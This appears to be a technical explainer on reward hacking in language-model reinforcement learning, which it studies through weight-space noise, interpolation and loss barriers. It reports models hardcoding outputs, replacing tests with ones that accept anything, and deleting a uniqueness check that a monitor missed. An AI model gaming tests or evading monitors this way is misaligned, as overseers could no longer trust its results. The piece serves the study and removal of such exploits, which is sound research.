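# Comparing reward-exploiting and honest models in weight space: noise, interpolation and loss barriers

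## Exploiting and honest checkpoints, and how their weights are compared

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an action or an answer, a reward function scores the result with a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's *weights* so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The weights are the numbers (billions of them in a language model) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights alone define the model's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions or outputs, which is usually written π_θ, where θ stands for all the weights. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), a comparison of fine-tuning methods for language models, describes training as a search for the θ that maximises the expected reward R(x) over the outputs x that the policy produces. Engineers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is a *checkpoint*.

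The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, and it usually only approximates what the developers want. For example, they reward a model for passing tests when they want working software, and for high ratings from a judge model when they want good answers. The *true reward* measures what they want, such as correctness on unseen cases, and they use it for evaluation, not training. An *exploit*, or reward hack, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without doing what the developers want.

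Suppose two coding models each have to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and each earns a reward of 1 if its function is right about 2000, 2023 and 2024. One writes out the calendar rule. The other writes a function that answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for every other year. Both earn the full reward, but the second function would fail a test on 2028. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave some of its coding agents a written policy that defines reward hacking as any approach that gets a passing score without a correct and general solution. The policy's examples include hardcoded outputs, like those in the second function, and tampering with the tests.

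*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with imperfect answer-checkers, classifies every output as a correct answer, a hack that the checker accepts, or a rejected answer. The expected proxy reward is therefore p = p_G + p_H, where p_G is the probability of a correct answer and p_H is the probability of an accepted hack. Only the sum affects the reward, so a checkpoint that solves 70 tasks in a hundred and hacks 10 gets the same proxy reward as one that solves 30 and hacks 50. The study uses a definition from Joar Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that one has a higher expected proxy reward but a lower expected true reward than the other.

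The *hack rate* is the share of outputs that use the exploit. In the pair just described, it is 10 per cent for one model and 50 per cent for the other. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures exploits by language-model agents with access to tools, the rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent when the experimenters hardened the environment, while task success stayed at about 83 per cent. Real models usually use the exploit in some outputs but not others. An *exploiting checkpoint* earns its proxy reward largely through an exploit, and an *honest checkpoint* earns it by doing the task as intended. The most direct way to get such a pair is to train one copy of a model against loose tests and another against strict ones.

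A checkpoint is a list of d weights, so it can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. We can then ask whether an exploit is isolated in that space or part of a broad region that also contains honest behaviour. An exploit may be isolated because it is narrow, so that a small change to the weights in almost any direction destroys it. Adding random noise to the weights gives evidence about this. An exploit may also be isolated because every path from it to an honest checkpoint passes through models that earn little reward, which can be investigated by evaluating models along paths between checkpoints.

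### Random noise and its length

Adding random noise to a checkpoint's d weights θ gives a perturbed model with weights θ + σε. Here ε is a list of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the typical change to each weight. A tester measures reward and hack rate for many draws of ε, then repeats this at larger σ. The checkpoint's *sharpness* is how much the reward falls at a given σ.

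The squared length of σε is σ² times a sum of d squared normal draws, which has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). When d is large, the standard deviation is much smaller than d, so the length is nearly always about σ√d. With σ = 0.001 and 7 billion weights, √d is about 83,700 and the noise moves the model about 84 units. This distance varies by less than a thousandth of a unit from one draw to the next. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, used the same σ on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight language model, and describe the draws as lying on a thin shell around the model.

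The distance of 84 units should be judged against how far training usually moves a model, and reinforcement learning moves language models very little. *PRISM* (2026) divided the length of the change by the length of the original weights for two models of 8 billion weights each. The result was about 0.0003 in both models for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.175 and 0.112 for mid-training, an earlier stage of training on selected data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a relative change of about 0.001 in the feed-forward layers of a 14-billion-weight model after 200 steps, and no weight moved by more than a hundredth of the standard deviation of its group. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports ratios of about 0.0014 for models of 7 and 32 billion weights, but it divides by the sum of the old and new weights, so the average change was closer to 0.003 of the average weight.

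These figures are ratios, but 84 is a length, so comparing them requires the length of the full list of weights. If a typical weight in a 7-billion-weight model is 0.02, a round number assumed for the arithmetic, that length is about 1,670. A relative update of 0.0003 to 0.003 then has a length of about 0.5 to 5, so the noise is roughly 17 to 170 times longer than the total change from reinforcement learning.

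Such noise need not wipe out what the model learned, because its effect depends on direction as much as length. For small σ and a checkpoint near a minimum, the loss rises on average by about (σ²/2)·tr(H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. This equals half the noise's squared length times the average curvature per direction, and in a large network most directions are nearly flat. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) moved trained image classifiers in random directions by the distance that separated them from a second, independently trained network, and accuracy hardly changed. Over five times that distance, accuracy held steady for a short stretch and then fell sharply.

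Because weight space has so many dimensions, noise also almost never moves a model far in any one chosen direction, such as from the exploiting checkpoint towards the honest one. The component of σε in that direction is a single normal draw times σ, or about 0.001, while the whole noise vector has a length of 84. Noise therefore tests whether an exploit persists at nearby weights.

A checkpoint's sharpness depends on how much training it has had. Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on small Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles and perturbed the checkpoints 300 times at each of several noise levels, from σ = 0.0001 to 0.002. Before fine-tuning, noise barely changed the mean reward and only widened the spread. After 100 iterations noise clearly lowered the reward, and after 500 the effect was stronger. On Sudoku at σ = 0.001, the perturbed models then scored several standard deviations below the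 original. The models were trained with evolution strategies, a method that works through random perturbations, so the same curves may not hold for other algorithms. Because an honest skill like solving Sudoku can become this fragile with training, an exploit that disappears at σ = 0.001 is notable only if an honest skill with comparable training survives the same noise.

### The straight line and its barrier

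To see what lies between an exploiting checkpoint θ_A and an honest checkpoint θ_B, the simplest route is the *linear path*

θ(t) = (1−t)θ_A + tθ_B, with t running from 0 to 1.

At t = 0.5, each weight is the average of its two values. Every point on the line is a complete model that a tester can run without further training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) evaluated 30 evenly spaced points per line. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026), a study of small networks that learn arithmetic rules, evaluated 51.

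If the loss L rises along the way, the path has a barrier, and the literature measures its height from two different baselines. The *mean baseline* is the average of the two end losses:

B_mean = max over t of L(θ(t)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)].

The *blend baseline* moves in a straight line from one end loss to the other:

B_blend = max over t of { L(θ(t)) − [(1−t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)] }.

Frankle and colleagues used the mean, as do Kiss and colleagues, who state the definition for two models of about equal loss. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) switched to the blend because, with it, a loss that changes steadily from one end to the other has no barrier. Lin and Wang also use the blend, following them.

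The mean and blend baselines agree when the two end losses are equal, but otherwise the choice between them can decide the result. Suppose the end losses are 0.30 and 0.10, and the loss at the midpoint is 0.22, which is the largest rise above the blend anywhere on the path. If the highest loss on the path is the 0.30 at the worse end, the mean baseline gives a barrier of 0.10, because the mean of the end losses is 0.20. The blend at the midpoint is also 0.20, so the blend baseline gives a barrier of only 0.02. In general, B_mean is always at least half the difference between the end losses, even when the loss changes evenly along the path. Exploiting and honest checkpoints differ on the true reward by construction, so the mean baseline would give a barrier on that measure between any such pair. The blend is therefore the right default. For rewards, the barrier is the largest drop below the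 blend of the two end rewards.

Comparing the loss with the blend can also be misleading. Suppose the loss starts at 0.10 at the honest end, jumps to 0.30 a tenth of the way along, and stays there. The blend at that point is 0.12, so the barrier is 0.18, even though no model on the path has a higher loss than the exploiting end. The barrier in this case reflects an abrupt switch in behaviour, so it is worth plotting the whole curve and not only reporting its maximum.

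Two models are *linearly mode connected* when the barrier on the line between them is about zero. Frankle and colleagues first stated this idea in full and showed how much it depends on a shared training history. They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights, with the data in different random orders, and then interpolated between them. When the orders differed from the very start, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing in every network but the smallest. When the copies shared the first part of training before the orders differed (3 per cent of training for the small ResNet-20, 20 per cent for the larger ResNet-50), the error stayed flat to within 2 per cent. Entezari and colleagues describe networks joined in this way as lying in the same *basin*. Lin and Wang saw a similar pattern when they briefly disturbed training. The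 later the disturbance, the lower the barrier between the disturbed and undisturbed runs.

Distance alone goes some way to explain this. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) derives the barrier between two trained models that branched from a common point. To leading order, the height at t is

½ t(1−t) · Δᵀ H̄ Δ,

where Δ = θ_B − θ_A and H̄ is a weighted average of the second-derivative matrices at the two ends. The height grows with the square of the distance, so that halving the distance cuts the barrier to a quarter. Now put in the lengths of real updates. If reinforcement learning changes the weights by 0.0003 of their length, two runs from one base model can end up no more than 0.0006 apart, whatever each of them learned. A flat line between such close neighbours is what one should expect by default. It is weak evidence that the exploit belongs to a broad region, whereas a clear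 barrier over so short a distance would be a striking result.

*PRISM* provides a comparison case with no exploit involved. It interpolated from a base model to its mid-trained version and then to the version after reinforcement learning, and scored the models along the way on 200 held-out mathematics problems. The pass rate rose from 17 to 76 to 80 per cent for Granite-3.3 and from 3 to 44 to 66 per cent for LLaMA-3.1, with no sharp barrier near the path. The two-dimensional map for Granite had only five points along each axis, so it could have missed a narrow dip.

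### Curved paths around a barrier

A barrier on the straight line does not prove that its two ends are cut off from each other. A model with just two weights is enough to see why. Let r be the distance of the point (x, y) from the origin and let the reward be

exp(−(r−1)²/0.08).

The reward is 1 everywhere on the circle of radius 1 and falls off on both sides, forming a ring-shaped ridge. The exploiting model is at (−1, 0) and the honest one is at (1, 0), so both earn the full reward. The straight line between them passes through the center, where the reward is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004. By the measures of the last section, this barrier is about as high as a barrier can be, but a path along the ring connects the two models with no loss of reward.

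A bent route can find the ring. The usual choice is a quadratic Bézier curve,

θ(t) = (1−t)²θ_A + 2t(1−t)θ_M + t²θ_B,

which starts at θ_A, ends at θ_B, and bends towards a third set of weights θ_M. It does not pass through θ_M: at t = 0.5 it is a quarter θ_A, half θ_M and a quarter θ_B. With θ_M at (0, 2), the curve between the two models on the ring is the parabola y = 1 − x². It touches the ring at the top, runs a little inside it on either side, and never falls below a reward of about 0.80.

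| t | Reward on the straight line | Reward on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.000004 | 1 |

The ring also shows that an exploit can be narrow and still be connected to the honest model. A step of 0.2 inwards or outwards from either model lowers the reward to 0.61, but moving along the ridge between them does not lower it. A noise test would detect the drop but not the connecting path.

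In a real network, θ_M has to be found by training. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) introduced the procedure in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. It keeps the two ends fixed. Each step draws a random t between 0 and 1, computes the loss of the model at that point on the curve, and changes θ_M by one gradient step to lower it. The steps repeat until the loss stops falling. They tried it on image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. On the straight line between two such VGG-16 networks, the error on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, reached 90 per cent, the same as guessing. Along the trained curves, error and loss stayed nearly constant. More than one such curve can join the same ends. Two paths with a single bend, trained from different random seeds, had their bends 29.6 units apart when the ends were 50 apart.

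Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same conclusion independently and at almost the same time. Their method, borrowed from molecular physics, places a chain of models between the two trained networks and moves each model towards lower loss, at right angles to the chain, until the chain settles into a low-loss path. The networks they connected were truly different, since the images that two of them misclassified overlapped by at most 70 per cent. Until then, trained networks had commonly been pictured as lying in separate valleys. These two papers replaced that picture with *mode connectivity*, the existence of a path without a loss barrier between two trained models. Frankle and colleagues then asked when the path could be straight.

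Draxler and colleagues also point out that the highest loss on a known path is only an upper bound on the true barrier, because a better path may exist. Finding a low-loss path therefore proves that two checkpoints are connected, but failing to find one can only make it more plausible that they are isolated, especially if the same method easily joins pairs of honest checkpoints.

Finding a low-loss curve between an exploiting and an honest checkpoint would not be very surprising, at least if the experimenter trains θ_M on the proxy reward, because such curves have been found between many independently trained networks. The proxy reward may stay high along the curve because the middle models cheat, because they do the task, or because they do some of each. Since p = p_G + p_H is the same in all three cases, the experimenter has to measure the hack rate along the curve to tell them apart.

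### The order of the units

A barrier can also appear between two models that compute the same function. The units in a hidden layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's position in weight space but not what it computes. This property is called *permutation symmetry*.

The straight line between two models with identical behaviour can pass through a model that no longer computes the same function. For example, a network might have two hidden units, each of which passes on its input if positive and gives zero otherwise, and add their outputs together. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1, the network returns |x| for any number x. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1, and the network still returns |x|. But averaging the two models makes both incoming weights 0, so the output is 0 for every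 x.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) state the general rule using a permutation matrix P: if you replace a layer's weights W and biases b with PW and Pb, and multiply the next layer's weights on the right by Pᵀ, the network's outputs stay the same. They count about 10^3498 equivalent arrangements for a plain three-layer network with 512 units per layer. Entezari and colleagues had conjectured that most networks trained by ordinary gradient methods would have no loss barrier on the straight line between them once their units were put in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues built algorithms that search for this order and used them to reduce the barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 to zero.

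The conjecture has limits. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a counterexample with solutions that no reordering can join, though ordinary training would not produce them. Their zero-barrier results needed very wide networks, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that widening networks alone steadily improves their plain averages, which eventually match the originals without any reordering.

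The difficulty is smaller for language models that start from the same pretrained weights. In *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining networks through their weights, Crisostomi (2026) notes that models fine-tuned from one base are much more linearly connected than models trained from scratch, partly because pretraining has already settled the arrangement of the units. The tester can usually interpolate between an exploiting and an honest checkpoint from one base model without matching their units first. If the policies began from different random weights, as those for simulated robots often do, the tester should match the units before interpolating, because otherwise a barrier may reflect only the order in which each network stores them.

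## Code models trained with loose and strict tests

The closest published case to a path between an exploiting and an honest checkpoint comes from competitive programming. A contest program must give correct answers within time and memory limits, and a training reward can enforce those limits loosely or strictly. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model under rewards of different strictness. They then tested models whose weights lie on the straight line through two of the copies, both between them and beyond each one.

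The exploit here is writing a slow program. Suppose the task is to count the pairs in a list of numbers that add up to zero. A brute-force program checks every pair, which takes 4,950 checks for a list of 100 numbers and about 5 billion for a list of 100,000. A faster program keeps a lookup table and goes through the list once. If the tests contain only short lists, both programs earn the reward, so training does not favor the faster one.

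### Six rewards and one starting model

The rewards form a family,

R_k(y) = 1 if program y passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise,

for k from 2 to 6, plus R_∞, which requires a pass on every test. Any program that earns R_∞ earns the other five as well. Lowering k therefore never costs an efficient program its reward, and only lets in more programs that fail on long inputs. Ordinary test collections can be loose in this way by accident. After training on CodeContests, a standard set of contest problems, a model ran out of time or memory on 28.9 per cent of its attempts at hard problems. The figure was 15.8 per cent after training on CodeContestsPlus, which has fewer tests but a much wider range of input sizes.

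Zheng and colleagues used two models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. One was CWM-SFT, a Meta coding model with 32 billion weights. The other was Qwen 2.5 7B, which they first fine-tuned on public reasoning data. They trained the 32B model in three settings. In pure reasoning, it thought once and then wrote its program. In tool use, it could run Python code while working. In agentic coding, it worked in a sandboxed terminal with files for up to 72 turns. The 7B model did only pure reasoning. Within each setting, the six runs started from identical weights and differed only in k.

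The researchers trained the starting model for tool use on successful attempts by a predecessor, which they had rewarded in an earlier round for timing its programs on large inputs. Even the tool-use run with the loosest tests therefore began from a model with some training in checking its programs' speed.

All the models were then evaluated on the full tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, 123 of them hard. The tests for each problem ran in order of input size and stopped at the first failure. Each attempt received one of four labels. A *correct* program passed every test. A *resource-limit failure* passed the earlier tests but then exceeded the time or memory limit, and a *correctness failure* gave a wrong answer or crashed within the limits. A *format error* was output that the grader could not read as a program. The share of resource-limit failures is a rough measure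 of the hack rate, since a slow program can still earn a reward under the loose tests.

One might expect the strictest reward to produce the best solver, because the evaluation uses the same full standard. In fact the solve rate hardly changed. The researchers repeated some of the 32B pure-reasoning runs with three random seeds each, with these averages after 6,000 steps:

| | Trained with inputs under 10³ | Trained with all tests |
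|---|---|---|
| Solved, whole benchmark | 61.7% | 61.6% |
| Resource-limit failures, hard problems | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Correctness failures, hard problems | 37.5% | 49.0% |

Strict training halved the number of slow programs but produced more wrong ones. The same shift occurred on individual problems, where 43.7 per cent of the resource-limit failures under the loosest reward became correctness failures under the strictest. It appeared only on problems near the limit of the model's ability. For the 32B model these were the hard problems, while for the 7B model they included the medium ones.

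### Between the two models

On the linear path θ(α) = (1−α)θ_loose + αθ_strict, the loosely trained model is at α = 0 and the strictly trained one is at α = 1. As α increased, the solve rate on hard problems stayed nearly flat, while correctness failures smoothly replaced resource-limit failures. The averaged models fell on the same trade-off curve as the separately trained ones, so averaging two checkpoints recovered a curve that had otherwise taken six training runs.

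The solve rate has no visible barrier by either baseline, since the two ends solve about equally many problems. The behaviour also does not switch abruptly between the two ends.

The flat average hides a good deal of change in which problems the models solved. They solved 24.4 per cent of the hard problems at every value of α tested, 28.5 per cent at none, and the other 47.2 per cent at only some. With ten attempts per problem, some of this variation must be luck, since a model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time. But luck alone would not make the overlap between solved sets depend on how far apart the models are in α. Models at neighbouring values shared more than 80 per cent of their solved problems, and the overlap fell steadily to about 55 per cent for the models furthest apart. The best single model solved 66 of the 123 hard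 problems. A pool of models from between the two ends solved 79, and adding models from beyond the ends raised the total to 88.

The researchers also built hybrids that took some layers whole from one model and the rest from the other. Every hybrid solved between 32.8 and 37.4 per cent of the hard problems, so good models also exist well away from the straight line between the two models. The two models differed by similar amounts in nearly all of their 64 layers, but swapping the middle 32 reproduced the whole change in behaviour, and swapping just eight of those produced about half of it. Swapping the first and last 16 layers had almost no effect.

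### Past the ends of the line

Zheng and colleagues name rewarded soups, a 2023 method from Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, as the closest precedent for their interpolation. The method averages the weights of models trained on openly different objectives. These averages trace a Pareto front, a set of compromises in which gaining more of one reward means losing some of another. Follow-up work in 2024 extended the averaging to reward models and to policies. One procedure from that year also moves a trained policy part of the way back towards its initial weights. Each stopping point gives up some reward but reduces drift from the original model's behaviour, and restarting training from one of these points improved the results further.

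In the code experiments, by contrast, the trade-off emerged from training rather than by design. The six rewards were nested, and a model could in principle have satisfied them all by writing programs that were both fast and correct. Once the trade-off had emerged, the weights could be used to move along it.

The formula for θ(α) also allows values of α below 0 or above 1. With α above 1, resource-limit failures fell below those of the strict model and correctness failures rose further. With α below 0, resource-limit failures rose above those of the loose model and correctness failures fell further. The solve rate stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. It dropped outside that range, mainly because models used up their output length before finishing a program, which the grader counted as a format error. The pattern held in all three settings and was clearest in agentic coding. In pure reasoning,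 the results were more scattered and the pattern broke down at less extreme values of α. The stable range was narrower for the 7B model, in which format errors dominated below α = −1.

A small calculation makes this less mysterious. A language model assigns each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If the weight changes are small enough that the logits respond to them linearly, averaging the weights also averages the logits. The model at α then chooses each token with probability proportional to

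π_loose^(1−α) · π_strict^α.

Suppose that at some point the loose model picks brute force over an efficient method 60 per cent of the time, and the strict model does so 30 per cent of the time. The odds are 1.5 and about 0.43. At α = 0.5 the formula gives brute force a probability of about 45 per cent. At α = 2 the probability is 11 per cent, and at α = −1 it is 84 per cent. These last two values come from applying the difference between the two trained models once more, in opposite directions. The calculation becomes unreliable when the weights move too far for the linear approximation to hold. The collapse at extreme α is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

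Earlier work extrapolated along a single training run. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that weights and outputs both change almost linearly during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Extrapolating the weights, with regular returns to real training, matched ordinary training with less compute. Without those returns, the predicted weights drift away from the real ones. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) fitted a line to the first 75 steps of a run and compared the predicted weights with the real ones. By step 500, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes had fallen from 0.72 to 0.35, and the predicted change was 2.7 times too long. A model at α = 2 only extends the difference between two existing models, so it is not a forecast of what even stricter tests would produce.

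Zheng and colleagues use that difference as a tool for suppressing slow programs. They define a steering vector v = θ_loose − θ_strict and subtract a multiple of it from the strict model. Since

θ_strict − λv = θ(1+λ),

subtracting the whole vector once gives the model at α = 2. An engineer who wants to remove an exploit therefore trains a second model that exploits more, and moves the first one away from it. The loose model is never deployed.

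On 141 medium and hard problems that both the strict model and the extrapolated model (α = 2) solved, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.27. On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, the extrapolated model's program was faster in 71 per cent of cases and ran 1.30 times as fast on average. A language model that compared the code attributed 47.9 per cent of the improvements to a better algorithm or data structure, and 32.7 per cent to smaller savings such as faster input and output.

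These figures cover only problems that both models solved, so they don't reflect any increase in wrong programs. The value α = 2 is outside the range in which the solve rate stayed flat, and pushing further against slow programs produces more wrong ones. The method therefore lets a developer trade one kind of failure for the other. Extrapolation was less useful in a second experiment, which combined a 7B model trained to succeed on its first attempt with one trained to succeed at least once in eight. Interpolation again gave a smooth trade-off, but at α = −0.5 and 1.5 the models did worse on both measures.

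### How much of an exploit this is

A slow program is a mild form of cheating, since it is usually a real attempt at the problem and involves no tampering with the prompt or the grader. The loosely trained model also gets too little of its reward this way to count as an exploiting checkpoint. In the seed runs above, at most 17.3 per cent of its attempts at hard problems were slow programs that a loose reward might have accepted, while models in this setting solved about 30 per cent properly. The strict model's figure was 8.7 per cent. The line therefore connects a model that sometimes writes slow programs to one that does so about half as often, and the true reward is about the same at both ends.

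Some of the slow programs were also wrong. A time limit can stop a program before its bug shows, so the researchers re-ran every resource-limit failure with 100 times the original time. Depending on the setting and the strictness of training, 15.9 to 40.3 per cent then passed all the tests, so they were correct but slow. Another 0.6 to 11.2 per cent gave a wrong answer, and 4.8 to 14.3 per cent ran out of memory. The largest group, 41.6 to 68.3 per cent, still did not finish. The researchers asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, several times whether the logic of each unsettled program was correct, took the majority answer, and checked disagreements by hand. After both steps, they reclassified 5.0 to 31.9 per cent of the original resource-limit failures as correctness failures, which barely changed the trade-off curves.

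The re-runs give weaker support in tool use than in the other settings. The loosest tool-use model had 140 resource-limit failures and the strictest had 89, but about the same number of programs passed with extra time (about 31 and 32, respectively). The whole drop therefore came from programs that execution never proved correct. The number of proven cases did fall in the other settings, from about 57 to 36 in pure reasoning and from about 37 to 19 in agentic coding. This does not refute the tool-use result, since 100 times the normal limit is little help to a brute-force program that needs 50,000 times as many steps as an efficient one, but the interpretation of that result depends on the judge.

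Brute force is sometimes the right choice. In one hard problem, bars fall through a grid until something blocks them. The loose model solved this problem in all five attempts and the strict model in none. In the attempts that the researchers print in full, both models began with the same efficient idea, which gave a wrong answer on the example. The loose model then switched to simulating the fall step by step, and its program passed the full tests. The strict model spent all six of its tool turns on variations of the efficient idea. Another problem asks for the largest palindrome of a given length that is divisible by a given digit. The loose model's program failed its own speed test, and the model noted that it was too slow but submitted it anyway. That looks more like an exploit, although the model had few turns left and nothing better to submit.

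The path experiment has other limits as a test of whether exploits are isolated. Zheng and colleagues tested straight lines and layer swaps but did not train a curved path. They also added no random noise, so their work gives no evidence about how narrow the exploit is in a typical direction. Both ends of the line share a starting model, which makes a flat line likely regardless of how the models behave.

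Models that share a starting point can still have a loss barrier between them. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolated between versions of one base model that different methods had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning, and measured the loss on the correct final answers. Some pairs had no barrier, but the loss rose sharply in the second half of the line between a model trained with a method called RIFT and one trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Part of the rise may come from the measure, which gives a higher loss to models that reason at length before answering, as the DPO model did. Even so, the result suggests that the loss need not have stayed flat between the code models.

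### Removing more blatant cheating from the weights

Tampering with tests is a much clearer exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a small number-puzzle environment for studying it. The model might receive 44, 19 and 35 and have to combine them to make 98. It gets one file for its solution and another with the test, and returns both. It earns the full proxy reward if its solution passes the returned test, so it can replace the test with one that accepts anything.

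Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B in this environment. They first fine-tuned it on example solutions, after which it cheated in 4.7 per cent of its outputs. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to replace the test in most outputs. Their method, GRAFT, is meant to collect the cheating in a removable part of the network. It freezes the original weights and adds two groups of new neurons to every layer. A monitor detects trivial replacement tests but no other kind of cheating. When it flags an output, only one group, the *forget adapter*, learns from that output. Both groups learn from all other outputs. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

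With the forget adapter in place, the model replaced tests in up to 38 per cent of its outputs. After the adapter was deleted, the hack rate for all kinds of cheating was 1.6 per cent, lower than before reinforcement learning. On a version of the task that allows no cheating, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than at the start. Penalising the flagged outputs worked worse. The model stopped replacing tests, but in about 26 per cent of its outputs it removed the check that each number appears only once, a change the monitor did not recognise.

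Deleting the adapter sets one block of weights to zero, which is a move through weight space. A model that cheats often and one that hardly cheats can therefore differ in a single known block, but here the training created that block. When the researchers let both groups of weights learn from every output and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time, so ordinary training evidently does not confine an exploit to one block. The difference between the loose and strict code models supports this, since the ten strongest directions of change in each layer accounted for only 10 to 19 per cent of it. Ward and colleagues compared the model only with and without the adapter, and did not test any points in between.

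Deleting the forget adapter removed somewhat more than a single trick. On LeetCode programming problems with a similar two-file layout, the trained model cheated on 39.6 per cent of outputs with the adapter and 9.9 per cent without it, compared with 11.5 per cent for the starting model. With the adapter, it cheated most often by writing the visible test's expected answers into its program, which it had no opportunity to learn from the number puzzle. The cheating depended heavily on the prompt format, however. In four of five variants that looked less like the training prompts, the model cheated about as often as the starting model even with the adapter attached.

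A larger test used supervised learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then told the model outright to subvert 99 new tasks. The model trained with GRAFT cheated on none, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the untrained model and 80 per cent for a version trained without routing. Without that instruction, models trained with most of the methods rarely cheated, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained only one model per method, so the exact figures could differ if the test were repeated.

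Other researchers have tried simpler ways to absorb an unwanted behaviour in removable weights. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freezes it and leaves it attached while a second adapter learns the task from mixed data. The first adapter is then discarded. Across nine set-ups, this method gave a better trade-off than its rivals between keeping the wanted trait and losing the unwanted one, though wide confidence intervals leave the size of the gain uncertain. GRAFT did better than inoculation adapters in Ward and colleagues' 32B comparison. A blog post, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, used a direction inside the network instead of labels, and succeeded in a toy coding environment but not in realistic ones.

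In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, with and without a loophole in the prompt. They compared the main direction of the total weight change after 20 steps with that after 80. In the clean run the two directions had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the run with the loophole the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. The proxy reward in the hacking run reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, so the model took up the exploit between the two measurements. One would expect this change in direction if the model had first learned some mathematics and then learned to cheat.

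They also tried to prevent this change in direction by training briefly on clean data to find a small set of trusted directions, then confining later updates to those. After two passes through the data, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53, whereas with ordinary training it had fallen to zero. Clean learning and cheating thus seem to use partly different directions, at least early in training. This is a preliminary study of one small model, and a new direction need not lead to a separate basin, because the loss can stay flat along the line between two models that differ in direction.

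The collapse of the true reward is the main reason the flat line between the code models might not hold for deliberate cheating. Both code models could still solve contest problems, and writing a slow program takes most of the same skills as writing a fast one. A model that has learned to replace tests may completely lose the ability to solve problems honestly. Ward and colleagues also saw this after ordinary training, when two of three runs collapsed and the average solve rate on puzzles that allowed no cheating was far below the starting model's. On a line from such a model to an honest one, the middle models might cheat half the time and solve puzzles the other half, and the proxy reward would then show no barrier. Or they might alter the test without making it pass and also fail to find a solution. Between the code models, slow programs gradually gave way to wrong ones, which doesn't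 show which of these outcomes to expect from deliberate cheating.

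## Classifiers that use a shortcut and classifiers that do not

The loose and strict code models differed only in how often they wrote slow programs. Image classification offers a sharper contrast, because an experimenter can plant a flaw called a *shortcut* and train one network that depends on it and another without it. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what the designers want the model to recognise. A classifier might identify ships by the water around them, and would then fail on a ship in dry dock. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained networks with and without a planted shortcut and looked for paths between them.

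### Planting a cue

The simplest dataset adds a 3×3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 pictures, in a place that depends on the class, so every plane might have it in one spot and every cat in another. Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, and finding a box is much easier than recognising a cat. If the box is always there, a network learns to use it and learns almost nothing else about the pictures. Two other datasets apply the same idea. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the colour of the box gives the first digit of the class number and its place gives the second. In Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 picture sits next to a picture of a piece of clothing, and the type of clothing identifies the class.

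The researchers trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13, two standard image networks, for 100 passes through the data. Call a network that saw the cue on a set share of its training pictures the *cue model*, and one that saw only the original pictures the *clean model*. Both do well on pictures with the box in place, so that score does not reveal which of them uses the box. Each network therefore also has to classify altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent, two idealised networks would score about as follows:

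| Test pictures | Network that uses only the box | Network that uses only the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Box in its usual place | near 100% | its normal accuracy |
| Box removed | about 10% | its normal accuracy |
| Box moved to a random place | about 10% | its normal accuracy |
| Box kept, picture swapped for a random one | near 100% | about 10% |

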